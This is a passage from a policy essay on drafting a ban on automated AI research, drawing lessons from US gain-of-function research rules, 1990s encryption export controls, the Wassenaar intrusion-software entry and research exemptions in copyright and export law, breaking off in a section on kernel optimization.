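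Congress has written the same test into criminal law. A person who knowingly possesses a biological agent can face up to ten years in prison if its type or quantity is not "reasonably justified" by a peaceful purpose, which can include "bona fide research". American judges may read such a broad test narrowly, as the Supreme Court did in 2014 with a similar law on chemical weapons. Prosecutors had used that law against Carol Anne Bond, who spread irritating chemicals on a rival's car and doorknob. Her purpose wasn't peaceful, so the wording seemed to cover her, but the Court refused to extend the law, which implements an arms treaty, to a local assault.

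An AI treaty could copy the reference to quantities in Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, since fixing a bug takes far less than 10^26 FLOP. The reference to peaceful purposes would be much less useful. Almost everyone agrees that spreading disease is illegitimate, but making AI cheaper or more capable is a peaceful purpose by any ordinary standard. A treaty that copied Article I would therefore allow nearly all automated AI research, unless its members first agreed that building more powerful models does not count as a justification.

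### Listing experiments, then listing germs

In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern". These would make a vaccine ineffective, make a germ resist useful drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or make it usable as a weapon. The committee wanted experts to review such experiments but did not propose banning them.

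The 2004 list applied to any germ, and an Australian experiment published in 2001 shows why that was sensible. Researchers trying to make mice infertile added a gene to mousepox, which does not infect people, and accidentally produced a strain that killed even some vaccinated mice. A list of dangerous human diseases would not have covered this work. The 2004 list might not have covered it either, because the researchers did not expect the result.

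The U.S. government had no general policy for dual-use research when a crisis began in late 2011. Two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how a federal advisory board first recommended that journals remove details from the teams' papers, then reversed itself. The board had no legal power over publication. Flu researchers agreed to pause the work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

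In March 2012 the government issued a policy on "dual-use research of concern", using a definition that the same board had written in 2007. A federally funded project needed closer scrutiny if it involved one of 15 listed germs and toxins and one of seven harmful effects could be "reasonably anticipated". Officials then decided whether others could directly misuse the results. According to Epstein, this policy would have caught the ferret experiments.

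Requiring both a listed agent and a listed effect kept the number of reviews small. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that officials had checked a few hundred projects on the 15 agents and found only a handful that met the criteria. But the list left out SARS and every other coronavirus. Lists also go out of date quickly. In February 2013, the Department of Health and Human Services created a stricter review for research that could make H5N1 bird flu spread among mammals. Around the same time, people in China began dying of another bird flu, H7N9, and the department had to extend the rule to cover it in August.

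### The 2014 funding pause

In October 2014, after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, the White House paused funding for some "gain-of-function" research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains that this term covers any mutation that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The pause applied only to projects "reasonably anticipated to confer attributes to influenza, MERS, or SARS viruses" that would make the viruses more harmful or help them spread between mammals through the respiratory route.

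The pause stopped 21 proposed studies, but the government later funded 10 of them through exemptions, according to Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. To qualify for an exemption, research had to be "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Either the definition had caught a lot of essential work or officials applied this standard generously, and in either case the exemption mattered about as much as the definition.

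Scientists disagreed about whether the pause had held back valuable research. In KENW's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017), Samuel Stanley, who chaired the advisory board, feared that it had delayed vital work. Others wondered whether the research would move to laboratories abroad. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, told Scientific American that the experiments had done almost nothing to prepare the world for a pandemic, and that the moratorium should also cover privately funded research.

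The most bitter argument was about NIH-funded research that continued at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Researchers there put spike proteins from various bat coronaviruses onto a related virus and tested the results in mice with a human receptor. Critics say the pause and later rules failed to restrict this work (Reason, 2025). NIH had decided the pause did not apply, but it told the researchers to stop and report back if a new strain grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. In 2021 NIH said the grant holder, EcoHealth Alliance, had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also says the viruses in the project were too different from the Covid virus to have produced it.

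In a 2021 Senate hearing, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that funded the Wuhan work, insisted that it hadn't. Epstein points out that they were using different definitions. Paul meant research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant research that met the government's test for special review. The term "recursive self-improvement" could easily cause the same kind of dispute.

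### Four reviews in seven years

The framework that replaced the pause in December 2017 defined its scope by the germ an experiment would create, whatever the researchers started with, and did not name any viruses. A project needed review above the level of the funding agency if enhancement would produce a germ that was "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent" in people. Reviewers also had to consider whether the new germ was a credible source of a future pandemic, because preparing for a disease that exists only because someone made it has little value.

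Only four projects ever went through this review. According to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* by ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, reviewers approved two bird flu projects that the 2014 pause had halted, but with changes to reduce the risk. Officials referred the other two projects for review in 2019 and 2024, and reviewers rejected the dangerous parts of both.

The figure of four is hard to reconcile with a survey of biosafety professionals that Epstein cites, in which 63 of 361 respondents said that their institutions did research that might create such germs. Some of them may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition. If they understood it, the framework missed most of the research it was meant to cover. Either explanation is a problem for a drafter who plans to rely on researchers to recognize forbidden work.

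The framework's wording also left gaps. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) report that the advisory board wanted to extend review beyond germs with a high fatality rate. Covid had a low fatality rate but did enormous damage because it spread so easily. The framework also exempted surveillance and vaccine development, even if they produced a dangerous germ. The board had suggested in 2016 that such work would usually not need review, and officials turned this prediction into an exemption. The board later recommended removing the exemption, because the danger of a germ doesn't depend on why someone made it.

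In 2022, researchers at Boston University combined parts of two Covid strains. Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) describes how NIH rebuked the university for not asking permission, while news outlets ran headlines about a deadly new virus. The new virus was less lethal to mice than the original strain. The university said it had no duty to ask because it had paid for the experiments itself, so the dispute was about funding as well as what the researchers had made.

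A May 2024 policy fixed several of these problems by covering germs likely to cause "moderate to severe" disease, removing the automatic exemptions and defining "reasonably anticipated". In Zimmer and Mueller (2024), Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus and called it much clearer than the old guidance.

Epstein found that the policy's strictest category applied to modifying "any pathogen", which would leave out a harmless microbe that researchers made dangerous. Writing "any microorganism" instead would have closed that gap. The wording also didn't cover a germ designed from scratch, perhaps with AI tools. And the policy dropped the requirement that a new germ be a credible source of a future pandemic, which Epstein considers the most important condition in the earlier rules.

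### The 2025 order and tuberculosis

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The White House objected that the policy relied on self-reporting.

The White House's 2025 order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. It covered work on any infectious agent or toxin that "could result in significant societal consequences" and would "seek or achieve" one of seven outcomes. The outcomes were almost the same as in 2012, but the order had no list of agents.

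The effect was clearest in tuberculosis research. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on the disease, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards. Officials had flagged 12 of them under the outcome that covers resistance to drugs and other treatments. Researchers often grow resistant bacteria deliberately, because the mutated genes can show how a drug works. The tuberculosis bacterium was not among the 15 agents listed in the 2012 policy, so that policy would not have covered these projects.

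Science magazine reported that 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, in an article that appears in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The requirement of "significant societal consequences" should have protected at least some of the tuberculosis projects, since the disease spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it with antibiotics. But research meets the requirement if it "could" have such consequences, and a defender of the suspensions could answer that a strain resistant to the best drugs would be dangerous if it escaped. The magazine also reported that officials had suspended antibody projects that didn't use a germ directly.

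NIH applied the order even more broadly than it was worded. According to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at the agency's infectious disease institute first listed projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they thought did not. NIH called the removals inappropriate, and its deputy director ordered a temporary pause for the full list. A project could then be paused because it might be dangerous gain-of-function research, even if the scientists best able to judge thought it was not.

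### The policy in force in late 2026

The U.S. government issued the replacement on July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the order's deadline. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could have "significant negative societal consequences". "Seeks" is a purpose test, "achieves" is an output test, and "substantial risk" covers an experiment that nobody intends to be dangerous and that has not yet produced anything. A drafter could use the same three tests for AI research, although each would be hard to prove in different ways.

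A second category covers research that "could potentially" produce one of these outcomes. Such research may receive funding only after an independent board confirms that it is not in the banned category. The policy doesn't explain how "substantial risk" differs from "could potentially". It does define "has the potential", which appears in neither test, in almost the same words that the 2024 policy used to define "reasonably anticipated".

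The policy describes itself as a shift from a list to a risk assessment. Its definition of a biological agent is wide enough to include microbes that spoil food or damage equipment, so the clause about consequences is the main limit on the ban. The policy's examples of such consequences are a surge in hospital admissions and a loss of trade. Under a footnote, reviewers should weigh medical benefits against the harm, so they could reach different decisions on two experiments with the same risk.

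ASPR describes the result as "a single, clear standard". Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter rules for years, says the possible readings "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, objects that researchers often can't predict what an experiment will do, which is why they run it. The American Society for Microbiology warns that the broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

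The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the board and 120 days to issue guidance to universities. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review system are both in place.

### Rules that AI drafters could borrow

The most useful idea is the 2012 policy's two-part test. An AI clause could cover only work that is on a list, such as designing optimizers or choosing training data for the largest models, and that has a specified effect, such as a threefold gain in training efficiency. A kernel that made training 5% more efficient would then be lawful even if kernels were on the list. A program that tripled the speed of hospital scheduling would also be lawful, because scheduling would not be on the list. A rule based on effects alone can lead to suspensions like those in tuberculosis research.

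A list of effects is likely to stay relevant longer than a list of specific germs or techniques. Drug resistance, transmissibility and host range were on the National Academies' list of effects in 2004 and are still in the 2026 policy, but the list of 15 germs has been dropped. Cheaper training will probably still matter to regulators when today's optimizers are obsolete, so a drafter could write the effects into the statute and let an agency update the list of techniques.

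A test based on what experts "reasonably anticipate" would also let an authority act before a discovery. The 2024 policy counted an outcome as reasonably anticipated if people with relevant expertise would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood", and excluded outcomes that were "technically possible, but highly unlikely". Some biologists objected that nobody can know the result of an experiment in advance. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent harm has to rely on predictions.

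For AI research, the answer depends heavily on whether experts judge one experiment or a whole program. Suppose agents test 200 training ideas, and each has an independent 1.5% chance of producing a large gain. Experts could reasonably call success highly unlikely for any one idea, so no single experiment would need review. But the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.985^200 ≈ 0.95.

An AI statute that borrowed the phrase should therefore apply it to the research program. This matters more in a company whose AI agents can run hundreds of small experiments overnight than in biology, where each experiment takes people weeks or months.

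A condition like the growth limit in the Wuhan grant could help when experts can't agree on a prediction. The limit let the research start but set a measurable result at which the researchers had to stop and report. A similar rule could require an AI company to stop and report if a method's measured gain in small tests passed a certain level, and software could halt the experiments automatically. Under the 2026 policy, researchers whose work unexpectedly appears to meet the definition of banned research must also stop immediately and notify their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours.

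### Review inside the institution

Biology's dual-use rules rely heavily on researchers and their institutions to judge their own work. Under the 2026 policy, the lead scientist must state in writing whether a project falls into either category. A university that does potentially dangerous work must have a review committee of at least five experts with no conflicts of interest. The committee assesses the risks and checks at least once a year that the researchers are following the agreed precautions.

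AI companies could easily set up such committees, and the members would understand the research far better than most officials. But they would be judging work on which the whole business depends, whereas a university that stops one project still has many others. The four reviews under the 2017 framework suggest that very few cases may reach an outside panel if the people closest to the research decide what to refer.

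The 2026 policy tries to deal with this by letting the independent board audit up to 25% of the projects that scientists have declared harmless. This is probably the provision most worth copying for AI, because it checks declarations that nobody would otherwise have a reason to question. Auditors could draw a random sample of a company's agent projects and read the logs, which would usually be more complete than a biologist's notebook.

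Speed is a bigger problem. The board should finish a review within 90 days if possible, but agents could complete more than a hundred 20-hour projects in that time, one after another. A board reviewing AI research would have to approve a program in advance, with fixed limits, much as a commander sets limits for an autonomous weapon.

### Differences that weaken the comparison

Most of these American definitions set conditions on government funding. Under the 2026 policy, an institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and up to five years of future funding for the life sciences. An agency can impose these penalties without proving a crime beyond reasonable doubt, so officials have been able to use phrases such as "highly virulent" that would be risky in a criminal statute. Epstein considers adding enhanced germs to the federal rules on dangerous pathogens, which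 also apply to private laboratories, but warns that courts might find the definition unconstitutionally vague. An AI ban with prison sentences would face the same objection.

Control through grants would also miss the companies that matter most, because private investors and customers pay for nearly all frontier AI research. Biology has a smaller version of the same gap. Trump's 2025 order demanded a strategy for privately funded research within 180 days, but the 2026 policy says officials will still "explore" the subject and that a complete ban would need new legislation. Universities that take federal money must report dangerous research that someone else funds. A similar condition in government AI contracts would reach some companies, though they could avoid it by giving up the contracts.

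AI also has no close equivalent to a list of germs. According to *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification*, officials based the list of 15 agents on the top tier of an existing federal register. The anthrax bacterium is the same organism in every laboratory, and the same list entry will still identify it in ten years. A regulator could list AI models by name or by the FLOP used to train them, but new models appear every few months, and a small change to an old one can give it new abilities.

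The largest difference is that a germ is a physical thing that a laboratory can lock in a freezer. Anyone who reads about an enhanced virus still needs skill and equipment to make it. A new training method is a file that anyone can copy in seconds, and a company with enough chips can use it the same day. The 2012 policy covered research that produced dangerous knowledge, but after a long argument over the ferret papers, the board recommended publishing them in full.

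The 2026 policy does not restrict purely computational research unless a foreign entity on a government list of concern takes part. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor AI in biology instead. A scientist may therefore use software to design a new virus, and the restrictions begin when a proposal includes plans to make it. This threshold is sensible in biology because the virus does not exist until somebody makes it. The closest equivalent in AI is the approved list of techniques for large training runs in MIRI's draft treaty. But a new method could already be on computers in a dozen countries by the time a company applied to start such a run.

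## What the control of cryptography shows

Cryptography resembles AI research more closely than biology does, because its sensitive products are also programs that anyone can copy. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the 1990s the US government tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad, because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. It dropped most of these controls in 2000. In 2013 it agreed with 40 other governments to control tools for breaking into computers, but the definition was so broad that security researchers feared for their own work. The governments corrected the definition four years later, and the episode is the clearest example of how to fix an overbroad definition of software research.

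### Limits set by key length

Until 1996 the State Department treated encryption software as a munition, so a company needed an arms export license to sell it abroad. From 1992 officials quickly approved mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits. A key of n bits is a string of n ones and zeros, and an attacker with no cleverer method has to try the possible keys one at a time. There are 2^n of them, so each extra bit doubles the work:

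2^40 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12, but 2^56 ≈ 7.2 × 10^16.

The limit on key length was easy to apply. Programmers knew the length because they had chosen it, officials could check it, and nobody had to argue about what a customer wanted the program for. Netscape made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for most other people.

But the government cared about how hard a message was to read, which also depended on the speed of computers. In 1995 a French student took eight days to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key, using idle time on other people's computers. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second. It found a 56-bit key in 56 hours and could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. Later that year the government relaxed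 export controls on most 56-bit products. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a technical review, and let people post encryption source code online if they told officials where it was.

A cap on training FLOP is almost as easy to apply as a limit on key length, but a regulator has to keep lowering it to get the same effect as training methods improve. Faster computers made a 40-bit key less secure, so the key limit hurt honest customers more each year and companies lobbied to raise it. Governments have much more practice at raising such limits than at lowering them. For example, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) lists an increase from 16 to 29 weighted teraflops in the speed at which computers become subject to export controls. Companies rarely object to a change that makes their products easier to sell, but they will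 object when a training run that was lawful last year becomes a crime. A drafter who relies on a FLOP cap should therefore put a schedule of reductions in the original text, while there is still enough support to pass it.

### Defining software by its function

Regulators also had to decide which programs counted as encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, noticed that the rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which convert any input into a short fingerprint that nobody can reverse. He wrote a program called Snuffle that turned a hash function into an encryption system, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department classified the code as a munition even though it left out the hash function and so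 couldn't encrypt anything by itself.

A ban on software for training language models would have the same problem. An optimizer written for weather forecasting may need only small changes to train a language model, so the ban would either miss the optimizer or cover much ordinary scientific software.

The rules also treated the same code differently depending on the medium. Anyone could send printed encryption code abroad, but sending it on a disk required a license. In the 1990s, supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, published its source code as books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. The government had reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, so authors were unsure whether they could export a book without a license.

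### Source code as speech

In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish Snuffle. Officials said he needed one for his academic paper, the source code and a set of instructions in English. He sued. During the case, President Clinton moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department, which continued to deny encryption software several exceptions available to other software, including those for published programs and fundamental research. Posting encryption code on the internet counted as exporting it unless the author kept foreigners from accessing it.

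The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein two to one. The majority reasoned that people write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a license therefore restrained speech before publication, which the First Amendment permits only with strict safeguards, and the majority found almost none. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had to decide within 90 days or refer the case to the president, who had no deadline, and an applicant who lost could not go to court.

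The majority called its holding narrow. It did not say that all software is speech, and it expressed no opinion on object code, the form a computer runs directly. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that encryption source code is mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, and that most people who obtain it want to use it rather than discuss it.

IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* lists the opinion as withdrawn later in 1999, when the court agreed to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and a trial judge dismissed the rest of the lawsuit in 2003 because officials were not threatening to enforce the rules against Bernstein. The withdrawn opinion binds no court, but its reasoning is still worth reading.

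Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, got a more durable ruling. He wanted to post encryption programs on his course website, and officials told him that four of his five programs needed a license. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas". But the court did not strike down the export rules. It said that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it, and that the government must show that the harm is real and that the restriction directly reduces it. The court sent the case back because the rules had changed.

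Other courts have since accepted that code is speech but still upheld restrictions on it. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York upheld a judge's order forbidding a magazine to post a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

How easily a statute on AI research could be defended in court depends largely on whether it forbids publishing code, running it or writing it. A license requirement for publishing a new optimizer would closely resemble the rules in Bernstein's case. To defend it, the government would want definite criteria, a short deadline and prompt court review, and even those might not be enough. Running an optimizer on ten thousand chips is much easier to regulate, since neither appeals court held that a right to publish a program includes a right to run it.

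A ban on writing code would be hardest to defend if it applied to people. A mathematician who writes down a training method has a strong claim to be expressing an idea. The claim is weaker for a company whose agents write code that no person reads, because the majority in Bernstein's case relied on source code being meant for people to read. Under the free speech cases, a ban limited to automated research would therefore be easier to defend than MIRI's rule, which applies to people and machines alike. No court has decided this, and a company might answer that its engineers do read the code.

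### The "intrusion software" entry of 2013

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary group of countries (41 in 2013) that agree on lists of military and dual-use goods. Each member then uses its own law to require licenses for exporting the listed goods. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) reports that Britain and France proposed adding surveillance tools to the lists after the Arab Spring, when evidence emerged that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents.

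The entry first defines "intrusion software" as a program specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus software, or to defeat a computer's protections. The program must also either extract or change data, or alter another program's normal execution path so that it carries out instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and a few other categories.

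The members controlled products specially designed for the "generation, operation or delivery" of intrusion software, or for communicating with it, and the technology needed to develop it, but not the software itself. This was a sensible way to target companies that sell complete spying systems. It also meant that people with infected phones were not exporting a controlled item when they travelled abroad. There is some evidence that the control worked as intended, since Just Security reported that VUPEN, a French company that sold hacking techniques, responded by selling only to approved government agencies in approved countries.

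The trouble came mainly from the clause on technology. To fix a security flaw, a software company often needs to see an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. An explanation of how to build the exploit helps the company fix its product, but it also counts as technology for developing intrusion software.

### The American draft and the objections

In May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, proposed a rule to carry out the agreement. Its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required a license for exports to every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. It expressly covered penetration testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks to find weaknesses. Officials would normally have refused a license for anything that supported "zero-day"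 exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. BIS admitted that the effect of the rule was "unknown" and asked whether it would harm legitimate research.

Almost 300 comments arrived. Hinck reports that Symantec, FireEye and other security companies thought the definition of intrusion software covered their defensive products, some of which hook into a running system and change its code. Researchers feared they would need a license to send an exploit abroad, or even to show it to a foreign colleague in the United States.

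BIS published answers to common questions to calm its critics, but EFF found that the answers contradicted each other. One allowed a researcher to send a working exploit to the maker of the flawed software without a license, but under another, information on preparing an exploit for delivery was controlled. BIS also pointed out that published information was exempt. EFF replied that researchers report many flaws privately, and that the maker may fix a flaw without publishing it. The exemption therefore failed to protect private reporting, which is some of the most responsible work because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers.

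It is unclear how much the international wording was to blame. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who advised the American negotiators, wrote in The Hill that every other member had already put the 2013 controls into its national rules. Hinck notes that the American draft made things worse by removing an exemption for widely sold software and offering none for security research. But the companies also objected to the international definition, and BIS decided that amending its own draft would not be enough. The United States went back to renegotiate, failed to get agreement in 2016 and succeeded in December 2017.

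### How the members repaired the definition

The members left the definition of intrusion software alone and changed the clauses that used it. The table shows the three main repairs.

| Original wording | Legitimate work at risk | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Products for the "operation" of intrusion software or "communication with" it | Security products that interact with hostile code | "Command and control" replaced both phrases |
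| Software for delivering intrusion software | Tools that install updates | An exclusion for updates that run only with the permission of the system's owner or administrator |
| Technology for developing intrusion software | Reports of security flaws and responses to attacks | Exclusions for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" |

The exclusion for updates has a second condition, which is that the updated product can't itself be intrusion software or a tool for creating, controlling or delivering such software, according to Dechert's *Export Controls* (2017). Without that condition, a spyware company could have avoided the controls by calling its product an update.

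The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure is the most useful model for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) explains that it covers identifying a flaw, reporting it to someone or analyzing it with them. The recipient must be responsible for fixing the flaw or coordinating the repair, and the purpose must be to resolve it. Purpose alone would be hard to prove, but an official can check whether the recipient was the software's maker or an emergency response team. The bureau can also request information about exports that rely on the exclusion, and exporters can't refuse to provide it.

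The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) created an exception that lets companies send these products to most countries without a license. The exception doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product against a computer system without the system owner's permission. Exporters still need a license to sell to most governments that worry American officials, but banks, insurers and hospitals receive favorable treatment in nearly every country.

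This rule drew only 12 comments. Some commenters wanted the exclusions to cover researchers who share exploits for general study rather than to fix a particular flaw. BIS refused, saying that much of what they described, such as explaining attackers' tactics, had never needed a license (Federal Register, 2022). BIS closed a gap in the final version. A company could have added encryption to a hacking tool to move it into the encryption category, then used an exception that had no restriction on misuse. BIS added this rule's restriction on misuse to that exception.

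The repair seems to have worked for most researchers, though people who privately exchange exploits may still need a license if they aren't responsible for fixing the vulnerability. It is less clear that the controls have stopped the trade in spyware. The European Union adopted them in 2015, but Hinck reports continuing revelations about European companies selling surveillance tools to dictators in the Middle East.

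Someone drafting a ban on automated AI research could follow the same method. A ban on any tool that "accelerates" AI research is as loose as one on any product that "communicates with" intrusion software. The drafter could keep a broad definition of automated AI research but ban only directing such research, then exclude named activities whose recipient an inspector can check. Time is a greater difficulty, because the international repair took 48 months. If the length of task that AI models can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow more than a hundredfold over a period that long.

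### The research exemptions in section 1201

In 1998, Congress tried writing research exemptions into a statute. Section 1201 of the copyright statute makes it unlawful to get around a technical lock on a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD, or to supply tools for doing so. It exempts encryption research and security testing, because researchers have to break locks to find out whether the locks are secure.

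The encryption exemption has four main conditions. The researcher must have obtained the copy lawfully, must need to break its digital lock for the research, must have made a good-faith effort to get permission and must not break other laws. A court also considers whether the researcher shared the results in a way that advances knowledge or in one that helps pirates, whether the researcher studies, works, or has training or experience in the field, and whether the researcher promptly gave the findings to the copyright owner.

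The exemption for security testing applies only if the computer's owner or operator gives permission and the tester acts solely to examine or correct a security flaw. A court then considers whether the tester used the results solely to improve the owner's security or shared them directly with the system's developer.

These conditions give a researcher little certainty beforehand. In 2001 Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and several colleagues withdrew a conference paper after the recording industry warned that publishing it could expose them to legal action. They had defeated experimental locks for digital music in a public contest run by an industry group. They later presented the paper, and the industry said it had never intended to sue, so no court decided whether the exemption protected them. An exemption that depends on a judge weighing several factors afterward can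 fail to protect even a researcher who would probably win in court.

The statute also allows the Librarian of Congress to grant exemptions every three years, which let people break particular kinds of locks for particular purposes. In 2015 the Librarian approved one for good-faith security research on cars, medical devices and consumer products, and later versions removed some of the conditions. But each exemption expires after three years unless the Librarian renews it, and it doesn't allow anyone to distribute tools for breaking the locks.

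Two of the conditions would work badly in a ban on AI research. A test of training and experience makes some sense for a human researcher, but it isn't useful for an AI agent, which may be highly skilled and still be doing forbidden work. A duty to seek permission would let AI companies obstruct outsiders who examine their models, which is a problem for any exemption that covers evaluation. The duty to tell the owner of the lock is more promising, because a dated message can prove that the researcher sent the report. The regular review is also worth copying, although AI changes a lot in three years.

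### Published and fundamental research

Export law has a much simpler exclusion for open science. It comes from a directive that President Reagan signed in 1985, when officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning from American universities. Under the current rules, export controls do not cover technology and software that come from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them. Research is fundamental if it is in science, engineering or mathematics, researchers ordinarily publish and share its results widely, and they have accepted no restrictions on it for commercial or national security reasons.

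The exclusion doesn't depend on how dangerous the subject is. A university laboratory keeps the exclusion by refusing contracts that let a sponsor block publication, and administrators can check for such terms by reading the contract. The exclusion also fits the purpose of export law, since there is little point in stopping a company from sending a foreign customer something the customer can read in a journal.

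In January 2025 the Commerce Department applied similar reasoning to AI. It announced that companies would need a license to export the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, but exempted models whose weights were already public. In May, under a new administration, it said it would rescind the rule.

A ban on automated AI research would target the discovery itself, so an exemption for published work could defeat the ban. If agents found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, publishing the method would give it to every developer in the world, as happened with the transformer.

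A drafter who mainly fears that one company will secretly get far ahead might still accept the exemption, because publication lets competitors and regulators see what the company's agents have found. The company would also have to give up its trade secrets. But for a drafter who fears fast progress in general, the exemption would protect the most harmful projects. A better version might exempt papers and teaching by people but still ban experiments that agents run.

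### Rules that depended on a border

Before an export, a company has to ask whether it needs a license, and it has to know who the recipient is and in which country. Most of the mechanisms in these rules use one of those facts, including the favorable treatment of friendly countries and the restriction on sales to certain governments.

Automated AI research can take place entirely inside one company. Export controls are already hard to apply to software that stays in one place. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its 2022 answers that running a penetration testing program from a server in the United States is not an export, even if the client is overseas, and that the export rules do not control services. A company that lets agents improve its own training code on its own servers is even further from an export.

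Even the exclusion for vulnerability disclosure is less useful inside a single company. It works because the person who finds a flaw is usually separate from the organization that repairs it, so the report has to pass from one to the other. At an AI company, the people who find a fault in the training code may work beside the people who train the next model, and both groups use the same files. A drafter would have to create an artificial boundary, for example by requiring a record whenever a method moves from the research team into a large training run. The exclusion could then cover repairing a specified fault but not adopting a new method.

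Exemptions for whole products are also a poor fit. Akin Gump's *Comparison of Encryption and Category 4 Controls and License Exceptions* shows that the encryption rules exclude items by their main function or by whether companies sell them to the mass market, while the newer exclusions for intrusion software depend on the activity. Classifying a product once works well for a browser because its encryption does the same thing for every customer. But the same AI agent might repair a shop's website and redesign an optimizer, and only an exclusion based on activity would distinguish the two jobs.

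Under export law, a company that isn't sure whether a product requires a license can ask the government, and this helpful procedure doesn't depend on anything crossing a border. Junger sent his questions to the Commerce Department on June 12, 1997, and had answers about three weeks later. The answers disappointed him, but he learned how the rules applied to him without risking prosecution. A ban on AI research could let companies ask about planned projects in the same way, provided the regulator had enough experts to answer before AI agents finished the work.

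## Keeping ordinary software engineering and kernel optimization lawful

Routine engineering is hard to separate from capability research because one change to a program can be both maintenance and a gain in capability. An inspector can check who received a report of a security flaw, or whether a laboratory's contracts let it publish, but no similar fact identifies routine engineering. For example, training code has to match each stretch of text with the word that follows it. If a programmer's mistake shifts every match by one place, the model learns to predict the wrong word. Correcting the mistake is a bug fix that might take one character, yet it could improve the model more than a year of research on optimizers.

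Some changes look like maintenance but alter what a model learns. *ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon paper on speeding up training, describes a setting that seems to affect only how chips communicate, but switching it on also makes them add up the corrections to the model's weights less precisely. The job still runs, so an engineer who checks only for crashes won't notice.

### How engineers make a kernel faster

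An AI chip has a large, slow memory and a much smaller, fast one. A kernel copies numbers from the large memory to the small one, does its calculation and writes the answer back. The chip often spends more time waiting for numbers than calculating. Engineers reduce the waiting by cutting big tables of numbers into blocks that fit in the fast memory, and by fetching the next block while the chip works on the current one. They also merge several steps into one kernel, so intermediate results never go back to the slow memory. The answer stays the same apart from tiny rounding differences.

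A faster kernel speeds up only its own part of the training run. If a kernel takes a share p of the training time and an engineer makes it s times as fast, the run takes

1 − p + p/s

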